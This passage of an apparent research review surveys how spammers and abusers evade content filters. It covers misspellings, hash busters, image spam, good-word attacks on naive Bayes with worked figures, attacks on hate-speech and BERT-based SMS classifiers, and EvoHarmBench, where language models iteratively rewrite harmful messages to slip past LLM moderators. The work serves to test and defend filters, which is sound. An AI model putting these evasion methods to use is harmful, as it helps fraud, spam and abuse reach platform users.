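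In one of those tweets, "triple threat" had become "triple approach". Both words are common and correctly spelled, so the reader gets no hint that the phrase was changed, whereas a misspelling shows that there is something to decode. Rewording can therefore make the recipient lose part of the message without noticing, and a test that measures only readability will not detect the loss.

Automatic rewording can produce much worse errors. Language Log's *Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law*, a 2023 blog post, collects phrases from scientific papers in which software had replaced technical terms with synonyms. "Speech recognition" had become "talk affirmation", "random forest" (a type of classifier) had become "irregular woodland", and naive Bayes had become "gullible Bayes". People first used this software to deceive search engines, turning one article into many so that they could fill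 networks of fake websites with pages that didn't look like copies. It also fools simple plagiarism checkers, which look for wording that matches earlier text.

A specialist can recognise "gullible Bayes" as "naive Bayes", but most other readers would be lost. Under the trade-off that Fillies and colleagues describe, this should deter senders who need to be understood. But someone running a fake website needs it to rank well in a search engine, and an author who wants a longer list of publications may not need anybody to read them. Such senders lose little if the text is hard to understand, so there is hardly any limit on how heavily they can disguise it.

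The phrases are useful evidence against the people who use them, because hardly anyone writes "irregular woodland" about machine learning by chance. The Problematic Paper Screener, a project that looks for suspect papers, lists 3,693 such phrases, so a simple word lookup can catch text that escaped an earlier check. This method may not keep working. Language Log predicted that language models would take over the production of fake papers and so remove the main sources of tortured phrases.

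Paraphrasing tools cause the same problem for software that tries to detect machine-written text. These detectors have to rely mainly on the choice and order of words, and a paraphrase changes both while keeping the argument. If the paraphrase is fluent, people can read it without having to decode anything.

Paraphrased machine-written text is harder to detect than paraphrased spam. A paraphrased advertisement for watches is still about watches, so a classifier that is better at interpreting meaning may catch it. An essay's argument gives little evidence of who wrote it, so the detector has much less evidence to use once the wording has changed. It is also not always clear what counts as an error. An essay that one program wrote and another paraphrased is still machine-written, but if a student has rewritten most of the sentences by hand, people could reasonably disagree about whether the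 detector should flag it.

### Added noise

Large email services save work by remembering spam they have already seen. A filter can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the text, instead of whole messages. If a spammer sends a million identical emails and somebody reports one, the filter can recognise all the others. Ending every copy with different random words prevents this, because changing even one character produces a different ordinary hash, and the report then identifies only one copy.

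Spam fighters call this random text a hash buster. Delio's Wired article *Random Acts of Spamness* (2004) quotes one that begins "Daphnia blue-crested fish cattle", from an advertisement for a sexual stimulant. Anthony Baxter, who helped develop the spam filter SpamBayes, told Delio that at least half of the spam he looked at now contained a paragraph or two of such text. Until recently he had seen it in one or two messages a week.

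Added words can also lower a message's spam score, as in the simulation by Dalvi and colleagues. The advertisement inside a sports report in the MTTM sample works this way. Only about three of the 121 messages in that sample used this method.

Spammers can add only so much irrelevant text because, as Baxter pointed out, people won't read a message with too much garbage in it. Suppose a filter compares messages by the share of words they have in common instead of looking for identical fingerprints. Two copies of a 100-word advertisement, each with its own 20 random words, still have 100 of their 120 words in common, or 83%. To get below half, the spammer would have to add more than 100 random words to each copy, so each copy would contain more random words than advertising.

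Some spammers got round this limit with white text on a white background, which readers don't see but filters still process. Honest senders have little reason to hide text, though. Suresh Ramasubramanian, who ran anti-spam operations at the email company Outblaze, told Delio that filters could learn to treat such text as a sure sign of spam. Steve Linford of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus regarded hash busters as proof that a sender knew he was spamming, and said that Spamhaus treated those who used them more harshly.

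Spam Resource's *What is Hashbusting?* (2010) called the trick a "lost cause" because almost every filter that looked for repeated messages used "fuzzy" checksums, fingerprints that still match when two messages differ slightly. These verdicts come from people who work against spam, and spammers kept using the trick for at least six years, which would be a little strange if it were worthless. Perhaps they had no reason to stop, because their mailing software added the words automatically and the trick could be worth using even if it worked against only a few outdated filters.

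### Change of format

Senders can keep a message's wording but put it in a form that the filter can't read properly. HTML is the code that tells a mail program how to display a message, and Fawcett gives examples in which spammers put HTML comments in the middle of words such as "Click here". The mail program ignores the comments and displays the words as usual, but a filter that reads the raw code finds only fragments. A space inside a word defeats tokenisation in much the same way, but the reader has to ignore the space to make sense of the word. Some filters responded by removing the false code before scanning a message and counting its presence as further evidence of spam.

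Putting the text in a picture stops the filter at an earlier step, because it has no words to split into tokens. Image spam grew from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006, according to *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* by Wang, Josephson and colleagues. Operators began to use software that recognises letters in images, and to compare fingerprints of images as they already did with text.

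Spammers then changed the pictures. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) shows random lines drawn across the text, speckled backgrounds, and pictures cut into pieces for the mail program to reassemble. Speckles were particularly useful because they made the letters harder for software to recognise and gave every copy a new fingerprint.

Wang, Josephson and colleagues separate these two purposes. In their account, a spammer first makes a template that letter-recognition software reads badly, for example with wavy or tilted text, and then produces many slightly different copies to defeat exact matching. They found four techniques for the template and 17 for the copies. Wavy letters in the template are harder for people to read too, but the variations between copies often don't affect the recipient, and some are just a few changed bits that nobody would notice. If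 the shop's address appears only in the picture, the recipient may also have to type it out.

Image classifiers of the time weren't much help. One cited by Wang, Josephson and colleagues caught about 85% of image spam but also flagged about 15% of legitimate images, far too many for an email service. Software has since become much better at reading text in images, but the experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that what a filter reads can still differ from what a screen shows.

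A simpler way to change a message's form is to translate a few important words and leave the rest, or, in Chinese, to switch between traditional and simplified characters. Word lookup fails if the filter's list covers only one of the languages, and a model trained on little text in the other language may misinterpret the message. In the 2023 tests, the three commercial products missed 38% to 76% of abusive messages altered in these ways.

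A recipient who knows both languages can read the message easily, but anyone else misses the most important words. Like code words, the method therefore works best within a community.

The table sets out, for each kind of disguise, the step it defeats and the work it leaves to the recipient.

| Family | Kind of disguise | Step it defeats | Cost to the recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelling | Look-alike characters | Word lookup | Usually none |
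| Misspelling | Spelling by sound | Word lookup | Hearing the word behind the spelling |
| Misspelling | Words split by spaces or symbols | Tokenisation | Joining the pieces |
| Misspelling | Messages split over several lines | Judging each message by itself | Reading the lines together |
| Rewording | Synonyms and paraphrase | Word lookup; matching with earlier text | Little effort, but possibly a changed meaning |
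| Rewording | Code words and abbreviations | Word lookup; meaning | Knowing or guessing the code |
| Added noise | Random or harmless text | Exact matching; word scores | Skipping the extra text, unless it is invisible |
| Change of format | Hidden markup | Tokenisation | None |
| Change of format | Text in images | Extraction of the text; exact matching if copies vary | Reading distorted letters, perhaps typing out an address |
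| Change of format | Another language | Word lookup; meaning | Knowing both languages |

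## Why crude classifiers are easy to game, and how much a better one helps

An operator's choice of classifier partly determines which disguises will work. A filter that looks up whole words treats "V1agra" as a new word, but one that compares short runs of letters can find the "agra" it shares with "Viagra". The usual options, roughly from least to most computation, are a keyword list, naive Bayes, a neural network trained for the task, and a language model.

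Crude classifiers are easy to game because they rely on a few features, most of which a sender can change without changing the message's meaning. Many also add the features up, so harmless words in one part of a message cancel out suspicious words in another.

Keyword lists are the crudest option, but they can look surprisingly good at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) reports that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his collected spam, with 1.2% false positives. He spent about six months writing such rules, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more of his legitimate mail.

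Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested the 58 keyword patterns that came with Microsoft Outlook 2000. One pattern required ",000", "!!" and "$" to appear together in the body of an email. The test used 1,099 messages that one of the researchers had received, 481 of them spam. The original patterns caught 39% of the spam, and they caught 53% once the researchers made them ignore capitalisation. The original patterns therefore missed 66 spam messages because of capitalisation alone, though the senders may not have been trying to evade the filter.

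A naive Bayes filter trained on the same collection caught 84% of the spam when the researchers counted a blocked legitimate message as no worse than a delivered spam. When they counted it as nine times worse, the filter caught 76%. In both cases a larger share of what it blocked really was spam than with the keyword patterns. (At 999 times worse, neither filter was better than having no filter.)

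### Getting a message past naive Bayes

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a naive Bayes filter blocks every message with a spam probability above 0.9, which is $\ln 9\approx 2.20$ in log-odds. An advertisement contains three words that are each 20 times as likely in spam as in legitimate mail, and its other words are neutral. Each of the three words adds $\ln 20\approx 3.00$ to the log-odds, for a total of 8.99, or a spam probability of 0.9999.

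The sender leaves the advertisement alone and adds words that are half as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Each one contributes $\ln 0.5\approx -0.69$, so the number needed is

$$n\ge\frac{8.99-2.20}{0.69}\approx 9.8$$

Ten harmless words are enough to get the message past the filter. If the sender also respells two of the three spam words in ways the filter has never seen, those words drop out of the sum, and the sender needs only two harmless words.

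| Message | Log-odds | Spam probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three spam words | 8.99 | 0.9999 | Blocked |
| Three spam words, nine harmless words | 2.75 | 0.94 | Blocked |
| Three spam words, ten harmless words | 2.06 | 0.89 | Delivered |
| One spam word, two respelled | 3.00 | 0.95 | Blocked |
| One spam word, two respelled, one harmless word | 2.30 | 0.91 | Blocked |
| One spam word, two respelled, two harmless words | 1.61 | 0.83 | Delivered |

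A stricter threshold doesn't help much. The three spam words give odds of 8,000 to 1 that the message is spam, and each harmless word halves those odds. If the operator blocks every message with a spam probability above 0.5, the sender needs 13 harmless words instead of 10, but the operator also starts blocking legitimate messages that seem only slightly more likely to be spam than not.

The example makes things easy for the sender in one respect, because it assumes that he knows which words the filter considers harmless.

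### Finding the good words

Adding such words is called a good-word attack. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how hard the words are to find. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but the maximum entropy filter sets all the weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

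In the first set of attacks, the sender got no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Adding common English words helped, but the sender needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them.

A better method was to pick words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam, using public collections of both. With the best list for each filter, 112 words would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 would do the same for maximum entropy. But the best list for one filter was the worst for the other. A sender who didn't know which filter was in use would have needed about 256 words from the most dependable list.

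In the second set, the sender can submit test messages and see the verdicts. He changes a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which gives him a message that is only just spam. He then adds one dictionary word at a time to this message, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. A longer procedure also compares the good words with spam words to find the strongest.

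| Method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

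These word counts are estimates based on the average weight of the words in each list. Lowd and Meek also ran the attack, adding up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 strong ones to each spam message. Naive Bayes then blocked 87% less spam, and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less. Lowd and Meek had set both filters to wrongly block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to users' labelling mistakes. The filters were even easier to fool when set to wrongly block only 5%.

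The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, where it missed 31% fewer spam messages, but it relied heavily on a few highly predictive features. Its strongest sign of legitimate mail could cancel 63% of the amount by which a typical blocked message exceeded the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, senders needed 60% to 100% more words to get past it, but it was still easier to game than naive Bayes.

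*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A program made small spelling changes to each email, checking the classifier's verdict as it went. Against logistic regression, which is essentially the maximum entropy method, it used about 80 queries per email and cut accuracy from 89% to 2%. The accuracy of a method that compares each email with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell only from 48% to 30%. But 48% is too low for a useful filter, so this is hardly an argument for less accurate classifiers.

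### Graham's case that the filters were winning

At around the same time, Graham (2003) argued almost the opposite in *So Far, So Good*, saying that the tricks spammers had invented against naive Bayes filters were failing. His own naive Bayes filter was catching over 99.7% of his spam in August 2003.

Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, warns that a filter which counts every token would be easy to fool with a big chunk of random text. Padding did little against his own filter because it counted only the 15 tokens whose spam probabilities were farthest from neutral. He shows a typical spam message with more than 15 tokens at a probability of 0.99. These fill all the places, so a mildly harmless word never enters the calculation. The limit doesn't protect against the three-word advertisement in the example above, because that leaves 12 places open and the sender needs to fill only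 ten.

He found that misspelling made spam easier to catch. In his filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had 0.9998. In log-odds, those are 4.2 and 8.5, so the misspelled word counted about twice as heavily. The gap was unusually wide for him because he wrote a lot of legitimate email about spam. The misspelled words in the worked example carry no weight only because they were not in the filter's training data. Once the filter is retrained on messages that contain them, they are worse for the sender than the originals, so a spammer has to be nearly the first to use each misspelling.

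Graham also wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail. Words such as "Lisp", a programming language, were strong evidence of legitimate mail for him but would not be evidence in most other people's filters. If filters were personal, a spammer could not tune a message on a copy of the filter at home and would have to send a test mailing for every change. This would make Lowd and Meek's query attacks much harder to carry out.

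Graham thought that only rewriting was likely to get spam past a filter. Software could insert random words or misspell existing ones, but it couldn't put a sales pitch into less spammy language. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. Any spammer can now ask a language model to do it. Graham was also optimistic because neutral language probably sells less, and that may still be true. It is hard to explain a mortgage offer without using "mortgage", "lenders" or "refinance".

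Much of the disagreement arises because the filters were tested under different conditions. Graham tested a personal filter on the spam he received, and he wrote in January 2003 that spammers had not yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters. By August he had been seeing spam designed to do so for only a couple of months. Lowd and Meek attacked a filter that all users shared, with methods designed to beat it. *Spam filter analysis* found that the performance of Bayesian filters drops drastically when an internet provider runs one for all its customers. So the 99.7% is good evidence that personal filters worked against senders who had barely adapted to them, but it is weak evidence of how well a single filter would work for everyone on a large platform.

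Over one month, Graham's filter let through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages. Two got through because they used words common in his own mail. Another contained a bland note about a finished homepage and a link to a pornographic site, so the sales pitch was on a page the filter didn't read. Graham suggested that filters should concentrate on the link, since nearly every spam message needs one and it is the hardest part for the spammer to change.

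### Neural networks on the same features

More complex classifiers don't necessarily use better features. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Four were neural networks that took whole words as input. Two others, one of them a plain logistic regression, used sequences of up to five characters.

The researchers automatically altered hateful comments and measured each classifier's F1 score for hate speech. As a defence, they added altered copies of the training examples and retrained each classifier. The table covers a word-based network trained on tweets and the character-based logistic regression, trained on Wikipedia comments. Because the training data differ, the drops in score are more comparable than the starting scores.

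| Change to the text | Word-based network | After defence | Character-based regression | After defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | | 0.75 | |
| Typos | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| A space inside each word | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 10 to 50 common words added | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

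A word-based network has a fixed vocabulary and treats everything else as the same unknown word. When a sender removes all the spaces, the whole comment becomes one unknown word, which leaves the network no known words to classify. More training can't fix this, because the next comment will form a different string that is also outside the vocabulary. The simpler classifier uses short runs of characters, so it is less affected by a typo or a missing space, which leaves many of those runs intact. When the researchers trained both on the same tweets, the simpler classifier scored 0.82 on ordinary text and the network scored 0.78.

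The other defences had mixed results. A spell-checker raised this network's score on typos from 0.40 to 0.67, but raised another network's only from 0.23 to 0.43. For the character-based classifiers, the researchers could delete all spaces before training and testing, which made changes to the spacing irrelevant and lowered F1 by at most three points. Word-based classifiers can't use this defence. The results somewhat overstate the benefit of the extra training, since each classifier was tested on the same kind of change it had trained on.

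For their final attack, Gröndahl and colleagues removed all spaces and added the word "love". The word-based classifiers scored 0.01 or less, and the character-based ones 0.52 and 0.55. The attack also worked on Perspective, Google's service for scoring how toxic a comment is. Perspective gave nine insulting comments scores between 0.88 and 0.99 before the change and between 0.15 and 0.37 after it. Google labelled anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic.

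Gröndahl and colleagues argue that the effect of added words shows why hate speech detection shouldn't be treated as ordinary classification. A classifier weighs everything in a comment, so it responds to how much of the comment is hateful. But a comment is hateful if any of it is, even when friendly words follow an insult. A keyword list avoids this problem because adding harmless text can't remove a forbidden word, so the researchers suggest reconsidering such lists.

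The suggestion has a drawback. When the researchers inserted a swear word into "I love you", its Perspective score rose from 0.02 to 0.77. A keyword list that reacts to swear words would make the same mistake every time, flagging harmless messages that contain one. It would also miss misspelled swear words, though it would still catch correctly spelled ones when other words are added.

These results are out of date for the particular products. Google had already changed Perspective by the time of the experiment, and one comment that an earlier group had disguised to score 0.20 scored 0.94 when retested. The point about features is less dated, because the networks failed due to how they divided text into words, and making them larger would not have changed that.

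### What a language model changes

BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT are language models that developers first train on large amounts of general text and then adapt to a task such as spam detection. They split unfamiliar words into fragments instead of discarding them, and they interpret each fragment using the words around it. In principle, this makes respelling and padding less effective. For example, the model can learn that a fake prize announcement is spam even when it ends with a polite line.

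Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT on a public collection of text messages. The model classified 98.75% of the test messages correctly and caught 66 of 71 spam messages. They made mild changes to a few spam messages, such as writing "URG3NT" for "URGENT", inserting extra spaces and adding "Thanks for your time." The spam probability mostly stayed high, and the model still caught every altered message that it had caught before the changes.

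In one case, replacing some of the characters in a spam message helped the model catch it, raising its spam probability from near 0 to nearly 1. This fits Graham's observation that disguise can itself be evidence of spam. When the researchers cleaned up the altered text before classifying it, the model missed the message again.

Hummel and colleagues say their result doesn't mean such classifiers are robust in general. They tested few messages, chose the changes in advance instead of searching for ones that worked, and used a small collection. They also didn't test a simpler classifier for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the resistance came from DistilBERT. The naive Bayes filter in the worked example would have withstood similar changes, since it still gives the advertisement a spam probability of 0.96 after one of the three spam words is respelled and four harmless words are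 added.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, ran a harder test. They took 300 spam messages and used a program to search for changes that would fool each classifier. In the visible attacks on spelling, the program could alter at most one character per spam keyword, and it had to leave links and phone numbers alone. The researchers tested their own BERT classifier, trained on about 57,000 messages, and filters published by others, including two based on DistilBERT.

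The researchers' own BERT did well against visible changes, with 94.1% accuracy on spam with spaces inside keywords and 96.4% on spam with similar-looking characters, such as "0" for "o". The two DistilBERT filters scored 66% and 58% with spaces, and 75% and 62% with similar characters. A published filter also based on BERT scored 53% with spaces. The same kind of model can therefore be robust or fragile, and the training data probably explain much of the difference. Part of it may be that the researchers' BERT was trained on the same collection that supplied the test messages.

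Detection fell more when the program replaced Latin letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а". The two DistilBERT filters then caught only 32% and 28% of the spam. Salman and colleagues confirmed that such characters arrive intact on Android phones and iPhones. A better model is of limited use here, because the swap turns words into unfamiliar fragments before the model processes them.

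Exactly how much these filters lost is uncertain, because the starting figures may be wrong. One published model supposedly caught 99.7% of the 300 messages before any changes, but only 68% of the 5,000 spam messages from which they were randomly drawn, a gap too large to be chance. The scores on altered messages are low either way, and so are those of the filters people have on their phones. Mezo, the best of three messaging apps, fell from 90% to 47% with spaces inside keywords and to 41% with look-alike letters.

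Some spam also gets past stronger classifiers without any disguise. Salman and colleagues sorted 200 spam messages that the published models had missed, and more than half were promotions. Many of these combined an offer with otherwise legitimate content, and the models struggled when the wording was subtle. Graham had the same trouble in 2003 with spam that used the vocabulary of ordinary email.

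Larger language models can interpret such wording better, but there is less evidence on how well they handle senders who adapt. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes their robustness to adversarial attacks as understudied. Yang and colleagues' layout attack took only a few queries per message, which suggests that a sender who can keep rewriting may not need many attempts.

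## Testing a filter against senders who adapt

Hummel and colleagues picked their changes in advance, so theirs was a static test, which measures a filter on a fixed set of examples. Lowd and Meek's attack with test messages was an adaptive test, in which someone rewrites the content in response to the filter's verdicts. A static test takes little effort and is a good way to check that a filter still catches the disguises it used to catch. But it can't show how the filter will do against people who keep trying.

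An adaptive test takes more preparation, roughly in this order:

1. Collect bad content that got past the live filter.
2. Decide which rewrites count as the same message.
3. Decide what testers learn from each attempt, and how many attempts they get.
4. Have the testers rewrite a message, submit it, look at the verdict and revise.
5. Count a rewrite as an evasion only if it passes the filter and keeps the message.
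6. Run the filter on ordinary content at the same threshold and count the false positives.
7. Run the test again after every change to the filter.

Real evasions are a better starting point than invented ones because they show which disguises senders use. Operators mostly learn of them from user reports, which are biased because people report messages that annoy them, and somebody who wants to buy drugs won't report the dealer.

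The feedback in step 3 should match what senders get. A Roblox player sees hash marks within seconds, while a TikTok creator may only see that a video has few viewers. The number of attempts matters just as much, since Lowd and Meek's sender got by with far fewer added words after thousands of test messages. An evasion rate therefore means little without the number of attempts behind it. (If the filter's verdicts vary at random, testers also have to submit the same message several times to learn anything.)

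Step 6 measures false positives because a filter that blocks everything would pass any test of evasion. The threshold has to be the same in both measurements, or an operator could measure evasion with a strict filter and false positives with a lenient one.

### When a rewrite is still the same message

Researchers often leave step 2 to a program. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that an attack usually counts as successful if the rewrite passes a similarity threshold and changes the classifier's label. The paper proposes a "real" success rate, which counts only the rewrites that people judge to have kept their meaning.

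Counting only the rewrites that keep their original meaning can greatly reduce an attack's measured success rate. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports an experiment in which people replaced words in a text to fool a classifier. When they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural, 49% of their attempts succeeded. But other people judged that only 58% of the successful rewrites had kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones. On those figures, about 28% of attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. In many of the other successful rewrites, the classifier gave a different answer because the meaning of the text had changed.

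The wording of the question to the judges matters too. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. It suggests asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that the rewrite preserves the meaning, and accepting the rewrite if the average rating reaches a threshold set in advance.

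An even better test for a filter would show people only the rewritten message and ask what the sender wants from them, because recipients don't see the original. *SemAttack* (2022) reports a similar test. People labelled 93.7% of altered Chinese news texts correctly, against 94.0% of unaltered ones. On altered English reviews they scored 93.9%, about two points below their score on the originals, while a BERT classifier got every altered review wrong. The samples were small, with 50 altered texts in each language, and sorting a text into a category takes less understanding than following its instructions. Still, readers can sometimes understand an altered text without seeing the original.

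A test could also require that a rewrite look as if a person wrote it. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants judged over 3,000 texts, including the output of nine automatic attacks, and recognised 60.3% of the attacks as computer-altered. The paper concludes that such attacks don't work in practice on systems that deal with people. That seems too strong for filters, because a recipient can notice that software has altered an advertisement and still buy the product. The requirement makes more sense for a message that impersonates a bank, because the recipient has to believe that the bank wrote it.

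### EvoHarmBench

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, ran an adaptive test of language models as moderators. They collected 5,002 messages that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The messages involved pornography, abuse, spam, gambling, fraud and "traffic diversion", which mostly means luring users to a contact outside the platform. Moderation experts wrote down what each message really meant and how its sender had disguised it, and the team sorted the messages into 229 clusters by aim and disguise.

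Each cluster has at most 25 messages and one shared strategy, a set of written instructions for disguising them. A language model rewrites every message according to the strategy. The moderator, another language model, passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason. A judge compares the rewrite with the original and marks it from 1 to 5 for how well a person could still recover the harmful meaning. If $b_x$ is 1 for a rewrite that passes and 0 for one that doesn't, $c_x$ is the judge's mark rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of messages, the strategy's score is

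$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x b_x c_x$$

Another model reads the verdicts, reasons and marks and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher. This repeats for 12 rounds. One resulting strategy was to have the rewriting model hide the digits of a phone number in a story about departure times, buildings and floors.

The main measure, ASR@Readable, is the share of rewrites that pass the moderator with $c_x$ of at least 0.5. After 12 rounds, it averaged 80.3% across seven leading models. The table compares that result with the share of the original messages that each moderator missed. Jian and colleagues also tested each of three moderators on rewrites tuned on one of the other two.

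| Moderator | Original messages | Rewrites tuned on another moderator | Rewrites tuned on this moderator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 52.9–55.4% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 48.7–52.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50.3–52.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | | 88.8% |
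| Average | 38.4% | | 80.3% |

Abuse was the hardest to get through, with an average success rate of 62.5%, and pornography was the easiest, at 91.7%. This fits Rusert and colleagues' point that rewording tends to weaken an insult.

A static test can give no warning at all. In two of the ten clusters that Jian and colleagues list as most vulnerable, the moderators caught every original message but missed 94% and 86% of the rewrites. (That list doesn't quite fit the main results. Its worst pornographic cluster stands at 88.0%, which is below the average for all pornographic clusters.)

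Training on old examples hardly helped. Jian and colleagues took three much smaller models and trained each on 5,000 labelled messages from a real platform, half of them harmful. The evasion rate went from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model, 91.2% to 91.4% for another and 90.6% to 92.5% for the third. However, the evasion rate after 12 rounds is a rough measure of improvement. A filter that blocks a sender for ten rounds and then fails is scored the same as one that fails in the first round, although evading it takes much more work.

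### What the 80% depends on

The rise from 38.4% to 80.3% includes the effect of a language model's first rewrite as well as that of later revisions, because the lower figure is for messages that nobody had rewritten for the test. Jian and colleagues report that success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. For three moderators, the middle column of the table allows a rough split of the increase. A little under half of it remained when the rewrites had been tuned on a different moderator, so perhaps half came from learning the weaknesses of the one being tested.

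Every message in the test had already fooled some moderation system, and the team had used a language model to keep only those that showed signs of deliberate disguise. Ordinary harmful posts, many of them written plainly, would presumably be easier to catch, so 38.4% is not the share of harmful content that these models would miss on a real platform.

The result depends heavily on which model plays the sender. In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, judging and revising. When Jian and colleagues gave those jobs to Qwen3-32B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro still moderating, success fell from 73.0% to 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% for the original messages. With GPT-5.5 it fell to 12.3%, so the rewritten messages did worse than the originals. For 79% of requests, GPT-5.5 refused, returned a warning or wrote something that complied with the rules. But the judge changed along with the rewriter,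 so a stricter judge could account for some of the drop.

The simulated sender also had an easier task than most real senders. It revised a cluster of 25 messages over twelve rounds, making about 300 submissions, and each time it received an explanation of what gave the message away. Real platforms rarely give such detailed explanations, and many would have closed the account.

The moderators' instructions may matter even more. Under them, the model must let a text pass when the evidence is insufficient, to protect innocent users. Jian and colleagues argue that this leniency can't explain the increase by itself, because the instructions were the same for the original messages. But the leniency applies to unclear text, and the rewriting makes text unclear, so it could affect the rewrites far more than the originals. For example, the instruction on contact details requires clear textual proof,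 and a phone number hidden in a story about buildings arguably doesn't meet that standard.

Stricter instructions would probably have caught more rewrites and blocked more innocent messages. EvoHarmBench doesn't measure false positives, so it's impossible to tell how many more innocent messages would have been blocked. Jian and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the benchmark shouldn't count as a balanced assessment of a moderator. An operator could use it to compare how easily rewrites get past two moderators, but would need step 6 before choosing between them.

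The judge also sees the original text next to the rewrite, and checking whether a strange story could contain a known phone number is much easier than realising that it contains one. The first strategy in every cluster even calls for text that a person who has seen the original can easily connect with it. The pass mark is low too. A $c_x$ of 0.5 corresponds to 3 out of 5, which in the scoring guide for contact details is the score for a number that "requires substantial reasoning to recover".

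Jian and colleagues had people check the judge on 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. The people found that 83.8% of the rewrites accepted by the judge still conveyed the harmful intent, but so did 77.1% of those it had rejected. The judge's mark is therefore a poor guide to what people think. It agreed with them 60.7% of the time, and calling every rewrite harmful would have agreed 81.3% of the time. (One of the numbers must be wrong, since the table has 272 accepted rewrites and the team describes drawing only 260.)

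The paper treats 80.3% as a conservative lower bound because the judge rejected many rewrites that people recognised as harmful. But the judge also accepted some that people didn't recognise. Applying both error rates to the seven leading models gives a human-judged figure between 67% and 82%, depending on how many of the failed rewrites had got past the moderator. The people presumably knew the original too, since they had to decide whether a rewrite still conveyed its intent.

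These choices probably explain much of the contrast with the results of Fillies and colleagues, whose readers (also language models) did not see the original and stopped understanding code words before the detectors did. Messages that evade a filter may still be understood without the original, though, as most people found the hidden phrase in the layout attack by Yang and colleagues with nothing to compare it with. EvoHarmBench is good evidence that moderators which do fairly well on a fixed set of messages can do much worse after a few rounds of revision, but weaker evidence that four out of five rewritten messages would work on the people they are meant for.

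### Measuring evasion by the time it takes

Another way to score an adaptive test is to measure how long people need to find an evasion. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier was meant to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The team wanted to see how close to perfectly reliable a filter could get. The topic was arbitrary, but the task had to be one on which ordinary people could recognise a failure.

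Paid testers tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. They saw its score change as they typed and could submit a text once the score fell below 5%. Other people then checked that the text described an injury. Later, the testers got a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. Redwood retrained the classifier on the results, a method known as adversarial training. The training data included about 1,500 texts testers had written by hand, 12,500 machine paraphrases of them, and 4,900 texts written with the tool.

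| | Before adversarial training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per evasion, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Minutes per evasion, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Injuries missed in ordinary samples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The static test on ordinary samples detected no difference between the two classifiers, although one took about twice as long to fool. The final classifier was fairly robust to the evasions that testers had found against earlier versions, so it would have scored well on a fixed set of old attacks. But a tester with the tool could still get past it in under half an hour.

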